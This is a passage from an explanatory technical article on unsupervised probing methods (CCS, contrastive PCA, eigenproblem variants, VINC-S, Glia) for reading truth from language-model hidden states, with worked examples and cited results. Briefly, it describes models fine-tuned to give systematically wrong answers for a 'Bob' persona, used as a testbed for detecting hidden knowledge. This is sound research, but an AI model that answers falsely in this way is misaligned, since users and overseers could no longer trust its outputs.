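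A probe with thousands of weights and a few hundred pairs can reach a low loss in many ways, so its starting weights can affect more than which of the two mirror-image solutions it finds. Fry and colleagues trained 20 CCS probes for each of several models and datasets and compared their directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.78 overall, between 0.84 and 0.88 for DeBERTa and UnifiedQA, and 0.53 for GPT-Neo, on which CCS was right only 55% of the time.

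Schouten and Bloem measured the effect on accuracy by training CCS from 30 random seeds on each of their nine datasets. At the answer token, the seeds barely differed on five datasets: numerical comparisons, Spanish–English translations, the locations of cities, Amazon reviews and film reviews. The other four were less stable (mean accuracy ± standard deviation over seeds):

| Dataset | Answer token | Full stop after it |
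|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank (science statements) | 79% ± 10 | 82% ± 16 |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 71% ± 14 | 85% ± 6 |
| COPA (which cause or effect is likelier?) | 59% ± 6 | 48% ± 2 |
| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | 54% ± 6 | 54% ± 7 |

The averages hide some very large gaps. On SNLI at the answer token, the worst seed scored 49%, the median seed 86% and the best 90%. On EntailmentBank at the full stop, the worst scored 48% and the median 93%. So on these two datasets most seeds found a good probe, and some did no better than guessing. (The figures in the paper don't fully agree with one another. For EntailmentBank at the answer token, the mean of 79% is below the minimum of 84% given elsewhere.)

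These results cover every seed, whereas Burns and colleagues would have kept only the one with the lowest loss out of ten. Choosing by loss needs no labels and may well weed out runs that got stuck. It can't help when a wrong probe has as low a loss as a right one. Farquhar and colleagues prove that features unrelated to the class can reach the lowest possible loss. They ran 50 seeds per experiment and reported them all. In one experiment, the prompt described a character who deliberately gives wrong answers about companies. The probes differed only in their random start, but almost half predicted the character's answers about companies, while the rest mostly predicted the true ones.

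Schouten and Bloem suspect that the instability comes from the data. In their unstable datasets, the two members of a pair seem to differ in more than correctness, so a probe could find several directions. In COPA, for instance, one option often describes a happier event than the other. Schouten and Bloem also propose solving for the direction directly, which removes the random start but can still return the wrong feature.

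### Which of the two terms does the work

The name "contrast-consistent search" suggests that the consistency term matters most. Schouten and Bloem tested this by training probes with one term removed, on the five datasets where CCS had worked well. They used the symmetrised loss and averaged over seeds:

| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only | Consistency only, useless solution blocked |
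|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% | 59% |
| Translations | 99% | 96% | 64% | 74% |
| Cities | 99% | 98% | 70% | 67% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% | 64% |
| Film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% | 58% |

Performance fell by at most 6 percentage points without the consistency term, and by 26 to 35 without the confidence term. The confidence term works alone here partly because the probes have no constant $b$. With centred hidden states, the weighted sums then average zero, so the probe can't give every completion a probability near zero.

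The last column shows a test of the usual explanation of the confidence term, that it only prevents the probe from answering 0.5 for everything. A probe without a constant term gives that answer if its weights are all zero, or if the training data don't vary along its direction. Such directions always exist when there are fewer hidden states than dimensions in each state. Schouten and Bloem ruled out the first case by fixing the length of the weight vector, and the second by removing those directions from the data. Neither change restored the lost accuracy, and nor did both together. The changes did not harm probes trained with both the consistency and confidence terms.

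The confidence term rewards probabilities near 0 or 1, which require weighted sums far from zero. If the weight vector has a fixed length, the probe can only produce such sums by choosing a direction along which the hidden states vary a lot. Schouten and Bloem conclude that the confidence term pushes the probe towards high-variance directions.

The consistency term alone has the opposite tendency, as an example with two made-up directions shows. Along direction A, both members of a pair have a weighted sum of 0.01, so they are not opposed at all. But their probabilities are both 0.5025, which add up to almost exactly one, and the consistency loss is only 0.000025. Along direction B, the weighted sums are 3 and −2, which give probabilities of 0.95 and 0.12. The consistency loss is 0.005, about 200 times as large. The consistency term alone would therefore select A, which carries no information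 about the class. Adding the symmetrised confidence loss, which is 0.25 for A and 0.002 for B, reverses that choice.

They tested this interpretation by comparing the probes with the principal components of the hidden states, the perpendicular directions that account for the most variance. On film reviews, probes trained only for consistency had almost no overlap with the first few components. Adding the confidence term increased the overlap, and probes trained only for confidence had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the first component.

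High variance helps when the class is one of the largest differences in the data, but does harm when something else varies more. Contrast pairs are designed to make the class one of the largest differences, especially at the answer token. Schouten and Bloem argue that a probe should instead look for relative consistency, meaning that the two weighted sums in a pair should nearly cancel relative to their typical size. Direction B passes this test, unlike direction A.

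Fry and colleagues had earlier reached a similar view. They argued that CCS in effect makes the differences within pairs large and the sums of the pairs small. They wrote this trade-off directly into a new loss, with one parameter setting the balance. When tuned to imitate CCS, the new probes had a cosine similarity of 0.63 with CCS probes, not far below the 0.78 between CCS probes. When tuned for accuracy, which requires labels, they averaged 75.6% accuracy, against 71.1% for CCS. Fry and colleagues concluded that CCS owes its success mainly to the contrast pairs and not to its particular loss.

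The ablations support this only for easy datasets. Schouten and Bloem left out the four datasets on which CCS was unstable. The consistency term could matter more on those, because it is the only part of the loss that penalises a direction along which both members of a pair get similar scores.

### Negation, rewording and long conversations

The consistency loss compares "yes" and "no" after the same statement. It does not compare a statement with its negation, so a probe could have a loss near zero and still accept both. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) tested this on 16 models with pairs of harmful and safe statements about social groups. Some pairs differed only by the word "not", and others were worded independently, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields".

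CCS separated the safe statements from the harmful ones far more often in larger models. It reached 75% accuracy in 28% of the layers in models with at least 2 billion parameters, compared with 1.6% of the layers in smaller models.

To measure contradictions, Sadiekh and colleagues multiply the probabilities of "yes" after the two opposed statements, do the same for "no", and add the products. The sum is 0 if the probability of "yes" is 1 after one statement and 0 after the other, and 0.5 if every probability is 0.5. Across the layers of the larger models where probes reached 75% accuracy, the median was 0.41. Even these probes must often have given uncertain or contradictory probabilities, which fits Fry and colleagues' finding that a probe can classify well but give poor probabilities.

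As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed the contradiction score by 0.32 on average, while the score differed by only 0.07 between the negated and the independently worded pairs. So the probes were responding to the meaning of "not" and not just to an extra word. The comparison covers only models in which CCS had some success, and it reveals little about the effect of random starts because the researchers averaged ten runs.

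Text that comes before the question can also make a probe less accurate. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that CCS usually labelled questions better than chance when nothing preceded them. It usually did worse than chance on questions related to a long preceding conversation, so the meanings of the probe's two sides had partly swapped. It was not consistently reliable after a long conversation even on general factual questions.

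## Finding the class as a direction of high variance

The confidence term in CCS mostly pushes the probe towards directions along which the hidden states vary a lot. Contrastive principal component analysis (PCA), which Burns and colleagues introduced alongside CCS, computes such a direction in one step, whereas CCS takes ten random starts and 1,000 passes through the data.

### The procedure on four reviews

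1. Centre the "positive" and the "negative" hidden states separately, as for CCS.
2. Subtract within each pair to get $d_i = \tilde\phi(x_i^+) - \tilde\phi(x_i^-)$.
3. Find the top principal component of the differences, which is the direction $w$ of length one along which they vary most.
4. Classify each review by whether $w \cdot d_i$ is above or below zero.

Here are four reviews with centred hidden states of two numbers each:

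| Review | True class | After "positive" | After "negative" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | positive | (2, 3) | (−2, 2) | (4, 1) |
| B | positive | (1, −3) | (−2, −2) | (3, −1) |
| C | negative | (−2, 2) | (2, 3) | (−4, −1) |
| D | negative | (−1, −2) | (2, −3) | (−3, 1) |

Suppose the first number mostly records whether the completion is correct, and the second mostly records the length of the review, which hardly depends on the answer word. Over the eight hidden states, length varies more than correctness, so PCA on the hidden states themselves would pick out length. The subtraction removes most of it. To find the top principal component, one averages the products of the entries of the differences:

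$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_i d_i d_i^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 12.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches, and the eigenvalue is the stretching factor. For this matrix, the eigenvalue is also the variance along the eigenvector. The largest eigenvalue is 12.52, and its eigenvector is $w = (0.999, 0.043)$. The four reviews score 4.04, 2.95, −4.04 and −2.95, so the threshold at zero separates the classes. The vector $-w$ works equally well, so contrastive PCA, like CCS, does not determine which side is "positive".

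Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, proves that reversing any of the differences doesn't change the direction PCA finds, because $(-d)(-d)^\top = dd^\top$. The order of the statements in Vicidomini's pairs, such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet.", therefore doesn't matter, as long as one doesn't subtract the mean difference. If every difference were "true minus false", their mean would be the class direction, and centring would remove it. With "positive" and "negative" completions, the answer word fixes the order, so centring is safe if the classes are not too unbalanced.

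PCA weights each pair by the squared length of its difference, so pairs with longer differences have more influence on the direction it finds. In four small models, Vicidomini rescaled all the differences to the same length and got nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.966 to 0.984.

### What the variance rewards

Write $A$ for the score $w \cdot \tilde\phi(x^+)$ and $B$ for $w \cdot \tilde\phi(x^-)$. Contrastive PCA maximises

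$$\text{Var}(A - B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, B)$$

The two variances are large when the scores lie far from zero, much as the confidence term of CCS requires. The covariance is negative when one completion usually scores high and the other low, which is a form of consistency. For correctness in the example, the sum is 2.5 + 4 + 6 = 12.5. For length, it is 6.5 + 6.5 − 12 = 1, because the two completions get similar scores.

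The research group EleutherAI uses this decomposition to argue that contrastive PCA is better motivated than it looks. But because the formula sums the terms, a large variance can make up for a lack of consistency. For example, a third number in the hidden state might encode the model's prediction of how the text will continue, with a variance of 10 after each answer word and a covariance of +2 between the two. Its total is 10 + 10 − 4 = 16, which is higher than the total for correctness, even though the two scores in a pair tend to move together.

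The variance also depends on how balanced the classes are. Suppose the class contributes +1 to the difference for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, and a share $q$ of the reviews is positive. The variance of this contribution is $4q(1-q)$, which is 1 for balanced classes, 0.36 if 90% are positive and 0.04 if 99% are. In the 90% case, centring also moves the positive reviews to +0.2 and the negative ones to −1.8. Zero still separates them, but a little noise would push many positive reviews below it. *Ground-truth imbalance* is thus a problem for the whole family, as *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports for CCS and other methods based on contrast pairs.

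### Clustering the differences

Burns and colleagues see a drawback in using variance at all. One could double a hidden state's scale along some direction and halve the weights that read it in the next layer, and the model would behave exactly as before, but PCA might choose a different direction. Their alternative, bimodal salience search, looks for a direction along which the scores $s = w \cdot d$ form two tight groups, by minimising

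$$\frac{\text{Var}(s \mid s < 0) + \text{Var}(s \mid s \geq 0)}{\text{Var}(s)}$$

Scale cancels out of this ratio. The search has no exact solution, so they run it from 20 random starts and keep the best.

A search that ignores scale can choose the wrong direction. In the four-review example, the ratio is 0.04 for correctness but zero for length, because the length differences are all exactly 1 or −1. The search would therefore choose length and classify two of the four reviews correctly. With hundreds of reviews, such a coincidence is much less likely along any one direction, but it could still occur somewhere because there are thousands of dimensions to search.

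Farquhar and colleagues use k-means with two clusters. The algorithm starts with two centres, assigns each point to the nearer one, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. On the four differences, it can settle on centres at (3.5, 0) and (−3.5, 0), which gives the correct classes. K-means and contrastive PCA performed similarly in all their experiments.

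### How close this comes to CCS

Burns and colleagues found an average accuracy over five models and ten datasets of 71.2% for CCS, 70.2% for the bimodal search and 70.1% for contrastive PCA. They estimated the standard error of such averages at no more than about 0.8 points, so the gap is small. Contrastive PCA achieves 95% of CCS's improvement over the 50% expected from guessing.

The gap between contrastive PCA and CCS varies by model. Contrastive PCA beat CCS on RoBERTa, 65.7% to 62.1%, but lost by about three points on T5 and UnifiedQA. On T0, contrastive PCA reached only 65.3%, against 77.6% for CCS and 79.0% for the bimodal search. Burns and colleagues left T0 out of the averages because its training had included most of the datasets.

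Emmons, an AI researcher whom Farquhar and colleagues cite, concluded from such figures that the contrast pairs account for most of the performance and that the consistency loss may matter little. Farquhar and colleagues largely agree. In Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, contrastive PCA and k-means did well and varied less between random seeds than CCS did. Contrastive PCA and CCS also gave the same answer more often than two independent classifiers of the same accuracy would. For example, two independent classifiers that are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of the questions. This agreement between the methods is weak evidence, because any two reasonable classifiers tend to be right on the same easy questions.

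The argument is convincing about the CCS loss but less so about consistency in general. The covariance term favors opposite scores within a pair, as Emmons also noted, so contrastive PCA still uses consistency but measures it more simply.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made a harder comparison in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". They then trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. They measured how much of the AUROC gap each probe closed between a floor that follows Bob's errors and a ceiling that follows the truth. Contrastive PCA and CCS both closed 54% of the gap, and the best labelled probe closed 75%. When they trained on all the questions, Alice's and Bob's together, contrastive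 PCA fell to 36% and CCS to 15%. Perhaps the probes trained on the mixture partly picked up the difference between the two characters instead of the truth.

### Contrastive eigenproblems

Schouten and Bloem keep the one-step solution but use it to look for relative consistency, the property they think CCS should aim for. Put the centred "positive" hidden states in the rows of a matrix $X_+$ and the "negative" ones in $X_-$, and let $X$ contain the rows of both. The sum and difference matrices are

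$$C = X_+ + X_-, \qquad D = X_+ - X_-$$

Fry and colleagues had built their loss from the same sums, $C$, and differences, $D$. If a direction $w$ gives the two members of every pair exactly opposite scores, then $Cw = 0$. If the members differ in a single feature, every row of $D$ points along that feature's direction. The sums should therefore vary less than the hidden states along the class direction, and the differences should vary more.

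The difference form of the method measures this by subtraction. Expanding the products gives

$$D^\top D - X^\top X = -\left(X_+^\top X_- + X_-^\top X_+\right) = -\left(C^\top C - X^\top X\right)$$

The probe is the eigenvector of the left-hand matrix with the largest eigenvalue. Starting from the sums gives the same eigenvectors in reverse order, so either matrix can be used. (Schouten and Bloem had hoped the two would give different directions, one for classifying and one for changing the model's behaviour.) In terms of scores, this form maximises $-2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)$, which is the contrastive PCA objective without its two variance terms.

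The ratio form divides instead. It solves $D^\top D\,w = \mu\, X^\top X\,w$, where

$$\mu = \frac{\text{Var}(A - B)}{\text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B)}$$

This is 2 if the scores in each pair are exact opposites, 1 if they are uncorrelated and 0 if they are identical. The table shows all three measures for the directions from the four-review example.

| Direction | Contrastive PCA | Difference form | Ratio form |
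|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 12.5 | 6 | 1.92 |
| Length | 1 | −12 | 0.08 |
| Expected continuation | 16 | −4 | 0.80 |

Contrastive PCA scores the expected continuation above correctness, and both new forms score correctness higher. The difference form still depends on scale, so it could select a very large feature with only a slight negative correlation. The ratio form doesn't depend on scale, but it needs either more pairs than dimensions or some way of restricting the search. With 600 pairs and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, there are many directions along which the scores cancel exactly in every training pair, whatever the class.

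In Schouten and Bloem's tests at the answer token, all of these methods did about equally well on the datasets where CCS was stable. The full stop after the answer was more revealing:

| Dataset | CCS, median seed | Contrastive PCA | Difference form | Ratio form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 92% | 56% | 93% | 94% |
| Translations | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Cities | 98% | 51% | 99% | 99% |
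| Amazon reviews | 93% | 53% | 93% | 93% |
| Film reviews | 88% | 87% | 89% | 88% |
| EntailmentBank | 93% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| SNLI | 85% | 81% | 87% | 87% |
| COPA | 47% | 49% | 48% | 47% |
| RTE | 57% | 58% | 58% | 56% |

Contrastive PCA failed on three datasets because the class was not the direction of highest variance. The new forms classified at least 93% of examples correctly on all three. On comparisons, the class was in the fourth principal component, which alone classified 94% correctly.

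Removing the random start does not improve on a typical CCS run. On SNLI at the answer token, the difference form scored 82% and the ratio form 73%, against 86% for the median CCS seed. On COPA and RTE, every method scored near chance.

### Eigenvalues as a check without labels

An eigenproblem returns several directions, each with an eigenvalue. If the members of each pair differ in just one way, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the others. If several eigenvalues are similar, the pairs probably differ in several ways, and the first direction may not be the intended one. Computing the eigenvalues requires no labels, so one can check them before trusting a probe.

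Schouten and Bloem compared the ten largest eigenvalues of the difference form at the answer token. On Amazon reviews, the largest eigenvalue stood out clearly. On COPA, the two largest did, and on SNLI the eigenvalues were more evenly spread. They were generally more evenly spread on the datasets where CCS was unreliable.

The check requires judgement, because Schouten and Bloem set no numerical cutoff, and nine datasets are a small sample. Several large eigenvalues are a warning, but a single large one shows only that something differs consistently within the pairs, which could be a distracting feature of the prompt rather than the class.

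### The COPA case

Each COPA question gives an event and two possible causes or effects, and the task is to pick the more plausible one. For example, one prompt gives the event "The bar closed" and the choices "It was crowded" and "It was 3 AM." To form a pair, "choice 1" is added to the end of one copy of the prompt and "choice 2" to the end of the other. CCS scored 55% with the median seed but 68% with the best, which suggests that the hidden states contain the answer but the probes usually fail to find it.

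Since two eigenvalues stood out, Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples with the most extreme scores along the first direction. In each of these, one option was distinctly nastier than the other, and it got the high score:

| Event | Option with the high score | Option with the low score |
|---|---|---|
| The host served dinner to his guests. | His guests went hungry (3.2) | His guests were gracious (−2.3) |
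| A man cut in front of me in the long line. | I confronted him (2.3) | I smiled at him (−2.9) |
| The smoke alarm went off. | I burnt my dinner (3.1) | I lit a candle (−2.2) |
| The shirt shrunk. | I poured bleach on it (1.7) | I put it in the dryer (−2.2) |

The more unpleasant option is the sensible answer in the smoke alarm example but not in the shirt example. When neither option was much more unpleasant than the other, both scores were close to zero. For "I pushed the gas pedal", the car accelerating scored 0.04 and the car door opening scored 0.33. So the first direction seems to have tracked sentiment, though Schouten and Bloem inferred this from reading examples and did not test it against sentiment labels.

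Sentiment can satisfy every constraint that a contrast pair imposes. One option is pleasant and the other unpleasant, just as one is right and the other wrong, so the scores within a pair are opposed. Centring doesn't remove the difference, because the pleasant option is sometimes choice 1 and sometimes choice 2. A method that looks only for consistency may therefore find sentiment instead of correctness.

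The second direction predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best CCS seed. The second component of contrastive PCA reached 71%, so looking past the first direction helped, but the new objective was not essential here. Identifying the second direction as the right one still required labels, or at least a person reading examples.

### More than one direction at a time

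Schouten and Bloem used negation to create a similar ambiguity deliberately. They took four versions of each statement about a city, affirmative and negated, with the correct and an incorrect country, and searched for directions that separate some versions from others. The first direction separated true statements from false ones. The second depended on whether the statement would be true with any "not" removed, and the third on whether it contained a "not".

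Vicidomini found a different order in Qwen2.5-1.5B, using pairs of true and false statements, some affirmative and some negated. The top direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.157 with the direction that separates true from false in both kinds of statement, but 0.959 with a direction along which true and false swap sides when the statement is negated. A probe along that second direction would tend to put "Paris is not in France" on the same side as "Paris is in France". The model, layer and method all differ from Schouten and Bloem's, so it is hard to say which explains the different order, but one can't assume that truth comes first.

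Mixing kinds of question can also spread the class over several directions. On factual statements from the CounterFact dataset, Vicidomini's single direction had an AUROC of 0.792, not far below a labelled probe's 0.854. On a mixture of CounterFact and TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions, the single direction's AUROC fell to 0.638, while the labelled probe's was still 0.841.

### Adding paraphrases

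A correct classification should also stay the same when the text is reworded. EleutherAI used this requirement in a method called VINC-S, short for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision. The method uses several phrasings of each completion and penalises a direction if paraphrases get different scores. Suppose three versions of one completion score 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9 along one direction, and 4, 2 and 0 along another. Both sets of scores average 2, but their variances are 0.007 and 2.67, so the penalty is much larger for the second direction.

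VINC-S maximises a weighted sum of four terms:

$$w^\top\left(\alpha A_{\text{conf}} + \beta A_{\text{inv}} + \gamma A_{\text{cons}} + \sigma A_{\text{sup}}\right) w$$

$A_{\text{conf}}$ contains the variances of the two groups of completions, and $A_{\text{cons}}$ contains their negative covariance. Both are computed after averaging over paraphrases. $A_{\text{inv}}$ is the negative of the average variance among paraphrases. The optional $A_{\text{sup}}$ uses labels to reward a gap between the mean true and mean false hidden states. The solution is again a top eigenvector. Contrastive PCA sets $\alpha = \gamma$ and the other weights to zero, and Schouten and Bloem's difference form amounts to setting every weight except $\gamma$ to zero.

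EleutherAI tested the method on the Alice and Bob models and called the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful". Averaged over all layers, the best settings had an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.611 for contrastive PCA and 0.63 for a simple labelled probe based on the difference between class means. EleutherAI said paraphrase invariance "might be slightly useful". The variance term improved results, which surprised EleutherAI, and the consistency term made them worse.

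That result is some evidence against dropping variance and keeping only consistency, which worked well at the full stop. However, Schouten and Bloem trained and tested on the same kind of statement, while EleutherAI's probes had to generalize to harder questions and to a character who gives wrong answers. EleutherAI also notes that its models had been fine-tuned to produce an answer, not to read one, so the hidden states at the answer token may have been unusual.

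A stronger invariance term can rule out features of the wording, but the probe could still confuse the class with features that a paraphrase preserves, such as whether a COPA story has an unpleasant ending.

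## MLP probes trained on entropy and confidence

CCS and contrastive PCA both classify using a single direction in the hidden states. Glia, which Scoville and colleagues proposed in August 2024, keeps the contrast pairs but uses an MLP probe and a different loss. This loss has no equivalent of CCS's consistency term.

### From two outputs to one probability

The MLP has two hidden layers and a single output, which passes through tanh and so lies between −1 and 1. The same MLP processes both members of a contrast pair. Call its outputs $t^+$ and $t^-$. A softmax over the two turns them into probabilities:

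$$p^+ = \frac{e^{t^+}}{e^{t^+} + e^{t^-}} = \sigma(t^+ - t^-), \qquad p^- = 1 - p^+$$

If the MLP outputs 0.8 for the "positive" completion of a review and −0.4 for the "negative" one, then $p^+$ is 0.77 and $p^-$ is 0.23. The outputs can differ by at most 2, so the softmax alone gives only probabilities between 0.12 and 0.88. Scoville and colleagues say in a footnote that they rescale the outputs. Stretching that range linearly to between 0 and 1, for example, would turn 0.77 into 0.85.

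CCS computes the two probabilities separately and penalises them if they don't sum to one. A softmax makes them sum to one, so a consistency loss would always be zero. The softmax also rules out two of the bad solutions that the CCS loss has to penalise, (0, 0) and (1, 1). The confidence term penalises the remaining one, (0.5, 0.5).

However, the softmax does not make the two outputs consistent with each other. It uses only their difference, as contrastive PCA does. The outputs (0.9, 0.8) indicate that both completions are right, and (0.05, −0.05) indicate little evidence either way, but both pairs give $p^+ = 0.52$. CCS would give very different losses to two pairs like these. With the softmax, a feature that gives both completions high scores can still determine the classification, provided that one score is clearly higher. This may not reduce accuracy much on easy tasks, where CCS also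 lost little accuracy without its consistency term.

### The loss

Write $p$ for $p^+$. Glia's loss combines two terms with weights of 1 and 10. If both apply to one pair at a time, it is

$$L(p) = -H_{0.7}(p) + 10\,\min(p,\,1-p)^{0.3}$$

where $H_{0.7}$ is the Rényi entropy with $\alpha = 0.7$:

$$H_\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\ln\left[p^\alpha + (1-p)^\alpha\right]$$

Entropy measures uncertainty. It is zero when $p$ is 0 or 1 and largest, at $\ln 2 = 0.69$, when $p$ is 0.5. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the Rényi entropy becomes Shannon entropy. A smaller $\alpha$ gives more weight to unlikely outcomes, so at $p = 0.01$ the entropy is 0.11 with $\alpha = 0.7$, compared with 0.06 for Shannon entropy.

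Scoville and colleagues describe the training as entropy maximisation subject to known constraints. The principle of maximum entropy is to assume no more than the constraints require, which is why the entropy has a minus sign in the loss. Without constraints, the best answer would be 0.5 for every review. The confidence term pulls the other way, and it is much stronger:

| $p$ | Entropy | 10 × confidence term | Loss |
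|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 8.12 | 7.43 |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 0.63 | 6.97 | 6.33 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.40 | 5.01 | 4.61 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.11 | 2.51 | 2.40 |
| 0.001 or 0.999 | 0.02 | 1.26 | 1.23 |
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The loss keeps falling as $p$ moves from 0.5 to 0 or 1. At $p = 0.9$, the entropy term cancels only about 13% of the confidence term's pull towards 1. A per-pair entropy term therefore hardly changes what the probe learns, and "entropy maximisation" is a misleading name because the loss is lowest at zero entropy.

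The exponent of 0.3 matters more. A probe might give one review a probability of 1 and another 0.5, or give both 0.75. Glia's loss is 0 + 7.4 for the first option and 6.0 + 6.0 for the second, so the first is better. CCS squares the confidence term, so for pairs of probabilities that add up to one, the losses are 0 + 0.25 and 0.0625 + 0.0625, and the second option is better. Glia's loss therefore favours probabilities near 0 or 1 for most reviews and near 0.5 for a few, whereas CCS favours moderate confidence on all of them.

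### One review or the whole batch

The loss has a serious flaw when it is computed separately for each pair. A probe that labels every review "positive" with complete confidence has a loss of zero, the same as a perfect classifier, because neither term measures how many reviews receive each label.

The entropy term could prevent this if it applied to the average probability over a batch of reviews, $\bar p$, and not to each review separately. Suppose the probe is certain about all ten reviews in a batch, so that the confidence term is zero. The loss then depends on how it divides them:

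| Division of ten reviews | $\bar p$ | Loss, entropy per review | Loss, entropy of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.40 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.55 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.63 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.69 |

In this version, the entropy term weakly favors an even split. If only two of the ten reviews are positive, the loss is just 0.14 higher for the true split than for an even one, a smaller increase than lowering a single review's probability from 1 to 0.99 would cause. The term would therefore do less harm on unbalanced data than calibrated prompting, which forces an even split.

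Scoville and colleagues don't write out the entropy term or say whether they compute it per example or per batch. The difference may matter less than the table suggests, because training moves in small steps. Suppose an untrained probe gives every review a 0.6 probability of being positive. The confidence term pushes each probability up about 20 times as strongly as the batch entropy pushes it down. At 0.9, the ratio is still more than 7. So even with batch entropy, a probe that initially favors one side can end up answering "positive" to everything, although better solutions exist. The starting point therefore matters, and Glia has a pretraining step that breaks the symmetry between the two sides.

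### Why centring does not protect an MLP

Centring makes this collapse impossible for a linear probe, because the differences within pairs add up to zero in every direction. (*What discovering latent knowledge did and did not find* suggests that equal medians would be a better requirement than equal means, because a few outliers can offset a mean without having much effect on accuracy.)

Burns and colleagues write that after centring the two groups "no longer form two separate clusters", and mention that non-linear probes can also work. But centring only aligns the means. Take two reviews and a single entry of the hidden state. After centring, the entry is 2 and −2 for the "positive" completions and 1 and −1 for the "negative" ones. Both means are zero. A linear probe can only use the differences, 1 and −1, which put the reviews on opposite sides. An MLP can compute

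$$\tanh(h - 1.5) - \tanh(h + 1.5)$$

which is −0.54 at 2 and −2, and −1.45 at 1 and −1. The "positive" completion gets the higher score both times, so the probe has gone back to detecting the answer word.

Rescaling each group to the same variance removes this difference, since both groups become 1 and −1, but it does not remove differences in the shape of their distributions. If the entry is −2, 1 and 1 after "positive", and 2, −1 and −1 after "negative", the groups have the same mean and variance, but a function that is high at −2 and 1 and low at −1 and 2 still separates them. The answer word probably affects a real hidden state in many ways, so an MLP with thousands of inputs has many chances to find a difference like this.

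*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) uses a stronger form of normalisation, called cluster-norm. It averages the two hidden states of each pair, clusters the pairs by these averages, and then normalises the "positive" and "negative" states in each cluster separately to zero mean and unit variance. This is meant to remove distracting features that differ between clusters, so that only differences related to knowledge remain. For an MLP, the same limitation applies within each cluster, because distributions with equal means and variances can still have different shapes.

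With 600 pairs and 4,096-dimensional hidden states, even a linear probe can generally produce any division of the training reviews except putting them all on one side, which centring prevents. An MLP adds only that division. For both kinds of probe, the loss alone can't explain a good result. Training must also tend to find the class before the alternatives, which depends on how salient the class is, where the probe starts and how long training lasts.

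### Nine probes, and which one to keep

Glia trains nine MLP probes and keeps the one whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 in total:

$$\text{confidence} = \sum_i \left|\,p_i - 0.5\,\right|$$

Burns and colleagues do something similar when they run CCS ten times and keep the run with the lowest loss. The softmax already makes the probabilities consistent, so Glia's loss depends on little besides confidence.

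Imagine four probes that have to classify the same 100 reviews:

| Probe | Probabilities | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the class | 0.95 or 0.05 for 80 reviews, 0.6 or 0.4 for 20 | 38 |
| Got stuck in training | 0.55 or 0.45 for all | 5 |
| Sorts by length | 0.97 or 0.03 for all | 47 |
| Collapsed | 0.99 for all | 49 |

Confidence is a good way to choose between the first two probes, but picking the most confident probe overall would select the collapsed one. Confidence tracks accuracy if the main risk is that a training run gets stuck, and if no other feature separates the hidden states more cleanly than the class does. Neither condition is easy to check without labels, but a collapsed probe is easy to spot because it gives every input the same answer.

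There is evidence that the conditions can fail. Fry and colleagues' CCS probes looked more confident on hidden states from UnifiedQA's encoder, where they were barely better than guessing, than on those from its decoder, where they were almost always right. This shows that higher confidence can accompany much lower accuracy, although the comparison is between two sets of hidden states, whereas Glia compares probes on the same ones.

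Canavan and colleagues tested whether confidence falls when a question has no right answer. They mixed solutions to school maths problems with political opinions, and trained linear probes and prompting methods on Llama 3.1 70B. A good method should give the solutions scores near the two extremes and the opinions scores in between. They measured how much of the variance in scores came from the maths, with 50% meaning that scores were equally spread out on both kinds of statement. Every method without labels for the task stayed below 60%, although some ranked the maths solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. A probe that judges maths well can therefore be about as confident about statements that are neither true nor false. They did not test Glia, but its loss rewards confidence in the same way on every example, whether or not the example has a right answer.

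Instead of choosing a single probe, Canavan and colleagues combined 128 or 256 random directions or principal components. They added the probes one by one, reversing a probe's sign if it disagreed with the ensemble so far on more than half of the examples. On a set of political claims, ensembles of principal components were the only methods whose answers followed factual correctness more closely than political leaning when the prompt asked about correctness. The ensembles didn't reliably overcome the other difficulties in the study. But a vote has an advantage over Glia's rule because a single very confident probe can't decide the outcome alone.

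### Describing the labels

The two texts in a pair don't have to end in "yes" and "no". Scoville and colleagues translate the class labels into descriptions that carry more meaning. Take a contract clause and the question whether it grants audit rights. The plain pair would be the clause followed by "Audit rights: yes" or "Audit rights: no". A translated pair could end like this:

- $x^+$: This clause gives one party the right to inspect the other party's books and records.
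- $x^-$: This clause does not give either party the right to inspect the other party's books and records.

With the plain label, the model must connect the word "yes" to the question and the clause for the hidden state at that word to reflect whether the answer fits. The description restates what the question means in words that the clause may also use, so the match or mismatch may be easier to find in the hidden state. The description is also more like ordinary text than the label is.

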